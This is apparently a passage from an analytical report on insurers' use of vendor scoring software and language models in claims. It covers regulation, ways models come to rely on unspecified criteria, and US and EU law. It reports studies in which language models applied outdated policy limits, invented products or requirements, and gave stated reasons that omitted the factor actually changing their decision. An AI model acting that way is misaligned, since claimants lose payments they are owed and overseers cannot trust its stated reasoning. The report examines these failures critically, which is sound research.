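ISO told potential clients that its Claims Outcome Advisor recorded every assessment and could alert a supervisor if an adjuster ran eight to ten of them in search of a higher number. Insurers have good reason to stop adjusters from inventing facts to reach a figure, but ISO promoted this feature as a way to preserve savings, and its paper describes no such alert for adjusters seeking a lower number.

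Pay can have the same effect as a supervisor's approval. According to one Westfield note, Ohio Casualty's Colossus goals were "tied to compensation." The note also seems to mention errors, so the goals may have rewarded accurate data entry rather than savings. The incentive is clearer where a company earns a share of the savings, as WISeR's contractors do, or where managers must keep nursing stays close to a forecast, as at naviHealth. Such a target can determine when coverage ends even if no guideline mentions it.

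Romano and Hunter want examiners to read performance reviews and pay records as well as tuning files. Examiners should also check whether staff raise or lower payouts when they override the score. If adjusters override it in 10% of claims and nearly always lower the payout, their freedom to disagree with the score rarely helps claimants.

### What an insurer needs from its vendor

An insurer can't fully explain a payment if it doesn't know how the vendor's score works. It needs the vendor's test results and documentation of the model's purpose, inputs, assumptions and known limits. It also needs the right to run its own tests, because a model that works well on another company's claims may work badly on the insurer's.

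The insurer must be told about updates before they take effect. The fraud detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5% of 98,000 honest claims. If an update by the vendor raised that rate to 7%, another 1,960 honest claims would be wrongly flagged, even though the insurer had changed neither its threshold nor its instructions. With notice, the insurer could run both versions on the same claims and postpone the update if the new version did worse.

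Finally, the insurer's staff need to be able to override the score, and the company needs a way to stop the system or return to an earlier version. In the August 2026 minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best added portability, meaning how hard it is to replace a tool once work depends on it. An insurer that cannot process claims without a vendor's program is in a poor position to demand changes.

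Imsirovic said that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls that an insurer runs itself. Insurers' bargaining power also varies. Everson gave the example of vendors that depended on their insurance customers, but Gyger and Bayerle (2026), in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, warned on behalf of the American Council of Life Insurers that smaller insurers have less leverage over vendors. Both can be true, since a large auto insurer can commission its own software while a small one has to accept the standard contract.

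### The NAIC's proposed registry

In December 2025 an NAIC working group proposed that vendors register with state regulators before insurers could use their data or models. The proposal, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), covered claims and would have let a state demand a model for review, for instance after complaints, and then approve or prohibit it. The version published on July 8, 2026, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower.

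| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before use | Voluntary |
| Lines of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Functions | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| If a vendor withholds information | State may bar insurers from using the model | State may bar insurers from using the model or data |

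A vendor that registers under the July draft would describe its governance, list the insurers that bought its products, report important changes, and agree to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. Each year, a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the vendor's controls work and that its products comply with state law.

None of this applies to injury valuation, fraud scores on claims, total-loss valuations or predictions of medical care. The NAIC calls the July draft the first phase of a broader framework, but the draft contains no timetable for adding claims.

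The working group narrowed its plan after receiving 23 comment letters. Many commenters opposed mandatory registration, saying it would raise costs and discourage innovation. They also questioned the states' legal authority and worried about trade secrets. In comments submitted alongside Gyger and Bayerle's, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association argued that "data" and "model" were so loosely defined that even a free internet search might count. It predicted that many vendors would leave the insurance market instead of registering. According to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing*, the working group's chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, replied that commenters had misinterpreted the plan.

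The December draft defined neither "data" nor "direct consumer impact", so the objection about scope was fair. That was a reason to write better definitions, but it did not require leaving out claims. Gyger and Bayerle themselves suggested a voluntary system for vendors of AI models used in pricing, underwriting and claims.

Laura Panesso, speaking for ISO and its parent company Verisk, argued for leaving claims out. She said that claims and fraud detection raise extra problems, such as protecting investigations and handling many kinds of claim, and that a narrower scope would mean fewer vendors to register and would fit the existing system for filing prices. ISO has a commercial interest because it has sold injury-valuation software. Everson replied that it was already unclear how insurers value claims, and that regulators tell consumers they lack a mandate to investigate. Eric Ellsworth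 of Consumers' Checkbook compared registration to the forms a vendor fills in for any new client.

At the same February meeting, Caleb Huntington of Massachusetts said twice that the discussion focused more on property and casualty insurance than on health insurance, especially utilization review, in which insurers decide whether care is necessary. Lapham agreed that regulators were more concerned about automation there. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) shows that the group still reached a consensus in March to start with pricing and underwriting.

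Starting with pricing is convenient, but it helps least with claims software, which regulators know least about. The American InsurTech Council, which opposed the December draft, pointed out that more than half the states already let vendors directly file models for pricing and underwriting personal policies. There is no comparable process for filing claims software.

Comments on the July draft closed on August 5. The working group discussed the draft a week later but did not adopt it, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for August. In September, Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) still described it as evolving. Even if the NAIC adopts it, some states may need new laws before they can keep vendors' information confidential, according to the draft.

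### Should vendors answer to regulators directly?

Insurers mostly want regulators to keep overseeing vendors through them. State insurance departments already have authority over insurers, and a policyholder's contract is with the insurer, which should not be able to blame a vendor for a wrong payment. The American InsurTech Council added that regulators could use their existing powers fairly quickly, whereas a new system for vendors might take years. It also feared that fixed compliance costs would drive out small vendors and leave insurers dependent on a few large ones.

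This approach works only if the insurer can get the information. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association said in its letter that insurers do not control their vendors' internal operations or documentation. It also objected that the law does not currently require many insurers to test models or secure regulators' access to them by contract. If so, an insurer might be unable to tell a regulator why a score fell because the vendor won't explain it.

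Direct oversight would let regulators examine a shared program once, instead of asking each of its users. Imsirovic noted that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a vendor, while one weakness can affect many insurers at once. For example, an error in Colossus's severity points would have affected every insurer that used them.

Romano and Hunter proposed in 2012 that states regulate companies such as CSC as advisory organizations, a category of licensed business that already included ISO. This would let regulators examine the vendors and order them to correct errors. CSC had already given presentations to regulators or legislators in at least four states, but none of the presentations mentioned the savings it advertised to insurers. Romano also recalled a 2006 meeting at which CSC discussed how new steps in the tuning analysis would make Colossus harder for regulators to understand.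 This account rests on his recollection alone. A duty to answer regulators' questions would have made it less useful for CSC to leave out the savings or make the software harder to understand.

Direct oversight of vendors could weaken insurers' responsibility if regulators let insurers treat registration as proof that a model is sound. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, asked whether an approved vendor would become accountable for following insurance law. Both NAIC drafts avoid this problem by keeping the insurer responsible for testing the model and complying with the law. A regulator can question the vendor about the model and still hold the insurer liable for the payment.

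For now, regulators rely on the indirect route for claims. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* notes that the NAIC's new questionnaire for insurers, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, could indirectly regulate administrators and other third parties. But The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the November 2026 draft lets regulators leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. That reasoning fails for a program like Colossus, which insurers use to value injuries, not to set the rates they file.

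## How can a system come to use a criterion that nobody specified?

An insurer may know who wrote its guidelines, set its thresholds and entered the facts of a claim, but not know everything that affects the score. A claim might score lower because of the claimant's writing style or because she rarely sees a doctor, although no designer, policy term or instruction named either as a reason. Such a factor is an unspecified criterion. It can enter through the outcome a model learns to predict, data that stand in for something else, chance differences between equally accurate models, or the way a language model processes a file.

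### The outcome a model learns to predict

The best-known case comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The software covered about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides, *dissecting algorithmic bias*. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

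The software accurately predicted future health care costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs to the dollar will rank the second woman as less in need of help, even if nobody designed it to penalize people who struggle to get care.

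*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validation would have missed the problem and cleared the model, because cost is easy to measure reliably. Researchers have since added this problem to their checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, for example, includes a question about whether the predicted outcome is a fair substitute for what patients need.

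*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center. The software also did not decide claims. Obermeyer and his colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version, so the fault could be fixed once someone looked for it.

Health insurers must also choose which outcome to predict when they estimate how much care a patient needs. The length of a past nursing stay depends partly on when the insurer stopped paying, so a model trained on records of those stays could treat an old refusal as evidence of recovery. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) uses mortgage applications to distinguish between disparities that a model inherits from biased past decisions and those that reflect real differences between applicants. An insurer that trains a model on its own past denials needs to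 make the same distinction, which will be difficult if the denials are its only record of which claims were valid.

### When payments become the next round's data

A score can also influence the data that the insurer later uses to update it. Suppose an insurer's program values a certain neck injury at $10,000, and settlements average 95% of the program's value because adjusters need approval to pay more but not to pay less. At each update, the insurer adopts the recent average as the new value. Ignoring inflation, the value falls to $9,500 after one update, $9,025 after two and $7,738 after five, which is about 77% of the original.

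Nobody decided to cut payments by 23%, and the cut would be hard to see. If prices rose by 5% between rounds, the fifth value would be about $9,880 before adjusting for inflation, so the average payment would look almost unchanged. The tuning procedure that Allstate agreed on with regulators might not prevent the cut, because a payment rate of 0.95 generally leads to a lower curve.

The figures are invented. The decline depends on settlements staying below the program's value, so it would stop if claimants' lawyers pushed settlements back up to that value. The insurer could also stop it by checking the program's values against something the program had not influenced, such as court awards. Unlike the other routes, this one affects rule-based programs as much as models that learn from data.

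### Factors that stand in for others

A model's scores can correlate with race, disability or income even when none of these is an input. The bias checklist describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These mainly identify people who use a lot of health care. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has few such entries in her records, so she may look healthier than she is.

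A proxy can also be a sensible factor. Credit scores, incomes and down payments are nearly universal measures of credit risk, but *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that they were a particularly large obstacle for minority applicants. An injury program might similarly treat a gap in treatment as a sign that the patient has recovered, when a claimant whose disability makes it hard to travel may just have been unable to get to the clinic. The insurer's choice of this criterion could therefore reduce payouts to disabled people, even though nobody specified that outcome.

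A model could learn who is unlikely to appeal. Suppose a health insurer trains a model on its past denials and counts each denial as correct unless the patient got it reversed. Patients with a relative's phone number on file appeal 30% of their denials, and patients without one appeal 10%. Both groups win 90% of their appeals, so 73% of denials stand in the first group and 91% in the second. The model learns to rate a denial as more likely to be correct when no relative's number is on file, even if the two groups' claims were equally strong.

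Deleting the phone number may not help, since the model could find much the same pattern in marital status or in who filled out the form. This example is also invented, but real appeal rates can be low, such as the 18% for skilled nursing denials. An insurer that used the other 82% as examples of correct decisions would be training its model largely on denials that nobody had appealed, whether or not they were correct.

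### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Even with a good outcome to predict and good data, training may not determine which factors a model uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification. Many different models can fit the same data and do equally well on the same test, so the test gives the developer no reason to prefer one of them.

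Suppose the staged crashes in an insurer's data nearly always involved both a particular clinic and a late police report. One fraud model might learn to rely on the clinic and another on the late report, and both would catch the same fraud. An honest driver who went to that clinic but reported her crash promptly would get a high score only from the first model. The random numbers used to start training could determine which model the insurer gets.

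*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic auto, property and health insurance claims. Each model judged the individual rules that applied to a claim and, in separate requests, decided whether to pay and how much. Two models were almost equally accurate about whether to pay.

| Share of cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision to pay or refuse | 80.1% | 80.2% |
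| The same, auto claims only | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| The same, medical claims only | 73.5% | 69.9% |
| Correct decision and correct amount | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| Every rule judged correctly | 36.9% | 14.7% |
| Correct decision, but at least one rule judged wrongly | 48.2% | 67.5% |

An insurer that looked only at the first row could pick either model, but the choice would matter to someone with a medical claim. Each of the six models reached the right decision but misjudged at least one rule in between 48% and 67% of cases.

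This evidence about the models' reasons is weaker than it may seem because the researchers asked about the rules separately. A wrong answer about a rule doesn't show that the model relied on that answer when deciding the claim. The two models also come from different companies, whereas underspecification can arise between two versions of one model trained in the same way.

### Language models in insurance decisions

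A language model's assessment of a claim depends on much more than the insurer's instructions, because the model learned from huge amounts of unrelated text. The model can therefore apply a rule that the insurer never wrote or one that no longer holds.

*EnvOS* (2026) tested the second possibility with ten generated insurance claims in which the policy changed. Without additional information about the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 applied the old limit in nine of them. It did better when given the current policy again just before deciding. An Opus model, also from Anthropic, made no such error. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that updating the policy document may not be enough to change the decisions.

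In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, recommended insurance products that were not in the guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. These invented products also led them to ask the underwriter irrelevant questions. The task was selling insurance rather than paying claims, and both models are much less capable than current ones. A claims model that invented a requirement could delay a payment while the claimant looked for an unnecessary document.

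The largest test on real insurance cases found little difference between groups. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) examined 7,166 requests that nurses had also reviewed. Their company's system uses language models to recommend either approval or human review, never denial. It disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's. Differences by age and by type of insurance plan, a rough proxy for income, were also small. The result for race was inconclusive, partly because only 920 cases could be used.

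The company tested its own product, using a measure of error that counts a wrong approval and an unnecessary review as the same kind of mistake. If the system wrongly approved 6% of men's requests and needlessly held up 6% of women's, the error rates would match, although only the women would have to wait. Selvaraj and colleagues also did not change details within a case, so we can't tell from the study whether an irrelevant detail affected an individual decision.

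### Experiments on complaints, loans and medical care

Researchers can test whether a system uses an irrelevant detail by changing only that detail. Most such experiments come from outside insurance. The closest to a decision on a claim payment is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which used complaints from customers of US financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

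Writing style had little effect on average. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no group's rate of monetary awards differed by more than half a percentage point. Decisions on individual complaints varied more. GPT-4o mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. For 14.6% of complaints, GPT-4o mini awarded money in some styles but not in others.

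Some rewrites changed a fact. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. After Priest removed the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o mini's rate of conflicting decisions was still 94% of the original rate. Relevant facts also affected all three systems' decisions far more than style did, so style mostly mattered in close cases.

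GPT-4o mini labeled 96% of the versions as written by someone young and 92% as written by someone college-educated, yet its decisions still varied with the style. An insurer therefore couldn't have found the effect by asking the model to describe the writer. Rewriting every complaint in one neutral style reduced GPT-4o mini's education and status gaps by about 90%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions detectably more consistent.

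In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated reasons mention the details that change their decisions. They gave seven models up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's gender, religion or tone. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. Every model had at least one unmentioned factor, and the effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

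Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version but said good credit outweighed them in the other. If a claims model behaved like this, the reason in a denial letter could be accurate about the file and still omit the factor that changed the decision.

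In the loan test, the effects of gender, ethnicity and religion favored women and minorities, the reverse of what many people fear. About a third of the effects detected across the loan, hiring and university admissions tests have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The paired versions were written by software, and some may have differed in more than the intended detail.

An experiment with newer models found that applicants' names had no reliable effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main comparisons, they changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a different race or gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much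 as any demographic difference did.

The profiles came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), in which names typical of white men had scored lowest. *AgentFairBench* described this as its result most likely to fail in a replication. The null result is encouraging, but it covers only names, which are one kind of irrelevant detail. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of 1,000 emergency cases, in which nine models gave medically unsupported recommendations that differed by housing status and income.

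Some apparent bias may be noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added demographic descriptions to medical questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. But models also change their answers when the question stays the same. *Instability Floors* (2026) found that this happened at rates of 2.5% to 23.7% in clinical agents across five models. The tasks were different, so the second result doesn't show that the first was noise, but a researcher has to rerun the unchanged question before attributing a changed answer to the added detail.

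### Changes to the model or the prompt

A claimant has little reason to care whether she lost the payment because of bias or noise. The insurer's choice of model and how it set that model up may affect her more.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of patients in pain. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes was significant after correction. But the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The configurations differed in model, numerical precision, and whether reasoning was switched on. Sometimes the prompt format and the software that ran the models also differed, so the results don't show how much each change mattered.

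If a health insurer's vendor switched from one such configuration to another, patients could get different decisions even though nobody had changed a medical guideline. A small change to the prompt can matter too. When Priest reversed the order of the possible remedies, Jev's probabilities changed almost three times as much as when it scored the same text twice. However, models' decisions don't necessarily change over time on their own. When Priest later reran GPT-4o mini on identical complaints, 97.2% of its decisions matched the earlier ones and the average outcome had not changed.

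### Do human adjusters do better?

As insurers can point out, adjusters also use criteria nobody wrote down, at least to some extent. Before the Australian insurer adopted the program that became Colossus, its payments for similar claims varied by more than 80%. In *InsClaimBench*, two pairs of claims experts independently judged the same synthetic files, and each pair agreed on about 91% of the judgments. Real files are messier, so adjusters probably agree less often in practice. The experts still decided correctly whether to pay in about 97% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 80% for the best model on the full set.

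Neither figure shows what caused the disagreements, but there is evidence on that from other fields. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. In another study they cite, half of the white medical trainees believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and these trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. These findings matter for injury claims because the adjuster or program often has to assess a claimant's pain from clinicians' records.

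Lending data are harder to interpret. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* found that differences in denial rates from 2018 and 2019 shrank by roughly half after accounting for applicants' finances and other factors. Discrimination may explain part of the remaining difference, but information missing from the data may also explain part of it.

Human adjusters also use criteria that nobody specified, so removing the software would not eliminate them. But this is less convincing as a defense of a particular model, because a model can apply the same criterion to every claim the insurer receives. Suppose one adjuster in ten cuts payouts by 10% for people who write badly. Those claimants lose 1% on average, and one who complains may get a different adjuster. If the insurer's only model has learned to make the same cut, they all lose 10%, and running the claim again will probably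 give a similar result.

Software is much easier to test than an adjuster. An adjuster would notice if she were given 36 versions of the same complaint, but Priest tested software this way with 1,000 complaints. An insurer that defends its model by saying that adjusters are inconsistent could give the model and the adjusters the same files to find out which is more consistent.

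## May an insurer act on a criterion that nobody specified?

An insurer may discover that its model lowers offers because of a factor nobody chose, such as the way a claimant writes. The main US and European rules on automated decisions don't directly settle whether the insurer may keep using that factor. Most of them cover who makes the decision and what information that person must consider.

### UnitedHealth's promise about who decides

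A US court considered a closely related question in the lawsuit over nH Predict, the program that forecasts how long a patient will need care. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Medicare Advantage members and the estates of deceased members alleged that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide coverage. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of their seven claims continue and dismissed the other five.

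The surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. They rest on a statement in the members' plan documents that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The statement did not mention AI. Tunheim reasoned that a court could use ordinary contract law to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had written.

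The other claims failed because the Medicare Act preempts, or displaces, state laws on Medicare Advantage plans that regulate the same subject matter as the federal standards, except laws on licensing and solvency. To decide the claim of insurance bad faith, the court would have had to judge whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict, and federal standards already govern how these plans make coverage decisions. The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes, which essentially require insurers to use reasonable standards for prompt, individualized evaluation of insurance claims, failed for the same reason.

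The remaining dispute is about who made the decision, and it may never address whether the reasons were good. Suppose a physician reads a patient's file and ends her coverage, giving some weight to a forecast that is shorter because she is married. UnitedHealth might still have kept its promise, because a physician made the decision. Another insurer could avoid this kind of claim by leaving that promise out of its plan documents, or by adding that it uses software.

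The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke the promise, because Tunheim had to take the allegations as true at that stage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that physicians determine medical necessity, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

In March 2026, the court in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The court did not order the company to produce the program's data, rules or source code, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The case could therefore end without the plaintiffs learning which factors affected the forecasts.

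The case nearly failed at the outset because members normally have to complete four levels of Medicare appeals before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement, partly because UnitedHealth allegedly issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that reached the late stages. If that is true, a patient could keep winning appeals and never get a court to examine how the company made its decisions.

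### Human decision-makers in health insurance

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota summarized federal rules as requiring a Medicare Advantage plan to determine whether care is reasonable or necessary, and to consider the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. CMS added in February 2024 that algorithms can help predict a patient's needs but cannot be the sole basis for coverage decisions, Becker's reports in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*.

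These rules work fairly well against a forecast that staff apply mechanically. Suppose nH Predict forecasts 17 days for the woman with the broken hip, and her notes on day 16 show that she still can't stand without help. The plan has to consider the notes and can't end coverage on day 17 just because of the forecast. But the rules only list what the plan must consider, and don't exclude other factors. If the notes are ambiguous, a factor that nobody specified could still determine the decision, even after a physician has read all of them.

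California's SB 1120 has been in force since January 1, 2025, and, according to Becker's, prohibits insurers from basing coverage decisions solely on AI algorithms. Becker's also describes a Texas bill from about the same time that would have prohibited insurers from using AI to delay, deny or modify claims, and allowed the state to audit them.

The difference in wording matters because an insurer can comply with a ban on decisions made "solely" by AI by adding a person, and it isn't clear how much that person must do. The former Cigna doctors who described signing 50 denials in ten seconds had, at least formally, made 50 decisions. The Texas bill would have covered reduced payments and delays as well as denials. It could also have stopped insurers from using fraud models to send claims to investigators, because it is hard to refer a claim without delaying it.

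Federal preemption limits how far states can regulate coverage decisions. The UnitedHealth ruling was not about California's SB 1120, but by Tunheim's reasoning, a state rule on how insurers make these decisions would probably not bind Medicare Advantage plans. He accepted that states can sometimes fill in details where a federal standard is very general, but found the federal standards on coverage decisions too specific for that. SB 1120 is therefore likely to matter most to patients with other kinds of health insurance.

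None of these rules helps the driver with the neck injury, because they concern decisions about health coverage and her dispute is with an auto insurer over the amount of a payment.

### When a score is itself a decision in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every kind of insurance. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

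The van owner's insurer would not be able to justify an automated decision on the driver's claim as necessary to perform a policy, because she has no contract with it. That justification would also be insufficient for most injury and health claims, including those of the insurer's own customers, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

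Insurers can avoid all this if a person makes the decision, so it matters when a score counts as the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed this in a case about credit. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

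In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was concerned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22. SCHUFA, which produced the score, would have escaped the duty to explain its logic because it only prepared the decision, and the bank generally didn't have the information needed to explain it.

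Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision at one company and only advice at another. Suppose two insurers buy the same fraud score. One refuses 97 of every 100 claims above the threshold, while the other investigates them and refuses 25. The score probably counts as a decision only at the first insurer. The CJEU gave no percentage, so an insurer that refuses 70 can't be sure whether its score counts as a decision.

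On this approach, an insurer's internal targets would be important evidence. If a European insurer held its staff to a forecast as tightly as naviHealth reportedly did, it would find it hard to argue that the staff did not draw strongly on the forecast, whatever formal authority they had.

The ruling applies less directly when an insurer builds its own model. The CJEU's case involved three parties, and the court reasoned in part that the bank lacked the information held by SCHUFA. An insurer with its own model would hold that information itself. A court could still find that the insurer's decision was based solely on automated processing if its adjusters just copied the score, but the court's reasoning would have to differ somewhat from the CJEU's.

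If a person genuinely decides, Article 22 does not prevent an unspecified criterion from influencing the decision. The GDPR's general principles address the problem more directly, because they require personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary, and the company must be able to demonstrate this. A health insurer that has not noticed that its model relies on whether a relative's phone number is on file, as in the earlier example, will struggle to show why the number is relevant to the claim.

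Germany has a more specific rule for scores that predict a person's behavior and that companies use to decide on a contract with that person. The data used must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognized statistical method, and can't consist only of addresses. The German court in OQ's case doubted that the rule was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that question to that court. Even a valid rule of this kind might not help claimants much, because a person's impatience could be demonstrably relevant to predicting what she will accept and still have nothing to do with what the insurer owes her.

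### How far the EU's AI Act reaches claims

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as "high-risk". These duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) set out how the Commission would apply the list.

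| What the AI system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Sets a price for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Checks a health insurance claim or determines the amount | No |
| Prices car or home insurance, or handles claims under it | No |
| Evaluates whether a person qualifies for an essential public benefit | Yes |
| Flags applications for such a benefit as possible fraud, for a person to investigate | Yes |
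| Summarizes medical reports for such a benefit, if the case handler must also check the reports | No |

The Commission reasons that checking a claim or determining a payment is different from assessing risk or setting a price, although it acknowledges that the result "might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance". This distinction is hard to defend from a patient's point of view, because a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a €20,000 operation loses more than one who pays €200 too much in premiums.

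The line is also less clear than the table suggests. The Commission defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver" services related to health or life insurance. It excludes the handling of claims once the insured event has happened. A system that uses a patient's risk profile to decide on prior authorization could arguably fit the definition, and the examples don't address it.

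A claimant's protection can therefore depend on who pays. The draft treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess applications for health care and select some for in-depth examination by an outside body, even though a case handler makes the referral. A private insurer could use similar software on its claims without triggering the duties for high-risk systems. In Europe, the rules on public benefits would cover decisions like Michigan's fraud findings against unemployed people, provided the software met the Act's definition of AI.

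The law firm William Fry, in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, notes that if one function of a system is high-risk, the whole system counts as high-risk. A health insurer that used one system for both pricing and claims could therefore bring its claims software within the rules. It could presumably avoid this by using separate systems.

Comments on the draft closed on July 23, 2026, and the final text may differ. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarizes the response of the Actuarial Association of Europe, which wants the Commission to look at a system's autonomy and human oversight instead of the line of business. That would make more sense than treating a health insurance price as risky and a refused home claim as harmless. But the association also wants to exclude established techniques such as generalized linear models, arguing that they are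 transparent, as US life insurers argued to the NAIC.

The high-risk duties will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems already in service before then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Even where the duties apply, they mainly concern how companies build and supervise a system. Better documentation might reveal a strange criterion, but it wouldn't determine whether the insurer may use that criterion.

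### Does the contract already give the answer?

Little law addresses this question directly, so the answer depends mostly on argument. One objection to unspecified criteria is that the policy already fixes what the insurer owes, or liability law does in a case like the driver's. If a homeowner bought cover for the cost of repairing water damage, the insurer can't pay less than that cost because of something the policy doesn't mention.

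This objection goes too far if it means that every factor must appear in the policy. Policies don't list evidence, and an investigator can use scorch marks to work out how a fire started even if the policy never mentions them. A better version of the objection is that each factor must help establish something that the policy or the law makes relevant, such as the cause, date or cost of the damage. The chance that a claimant will accept a low offer doesn't meet that test, however accurately a model predicts it.

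Insurers can reply that a model with learned weights may estimate the loss more accurately. Suppose estimates from an adjuster's table are off by $900 on average, while those from a model that also uses factors nobody specified are off by $600. Banning those factors would raise the average error by $300, and claimants would bear some of it. This is a good argument if the insurer measured the errors against final repair bills rather than past settlements.

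Another objection concerns authority. Insurers authorize particular people to decide claims, within limits, and sometimes promise customers that those people will decide them. If the outcome depends on a pattern that none of those people knew about, none of them judged that pattern a good reason to pay less.

Testing a model and approving it as a whole is a reason to hold the insurer responsible for what the model does, but it is different from approving each factor the model uses. An insurer might defend this approval by comparing it to hiring an adjuster without knowing all her habits, but hiring her does not mean agreeing to every prejudice she turns out to have.

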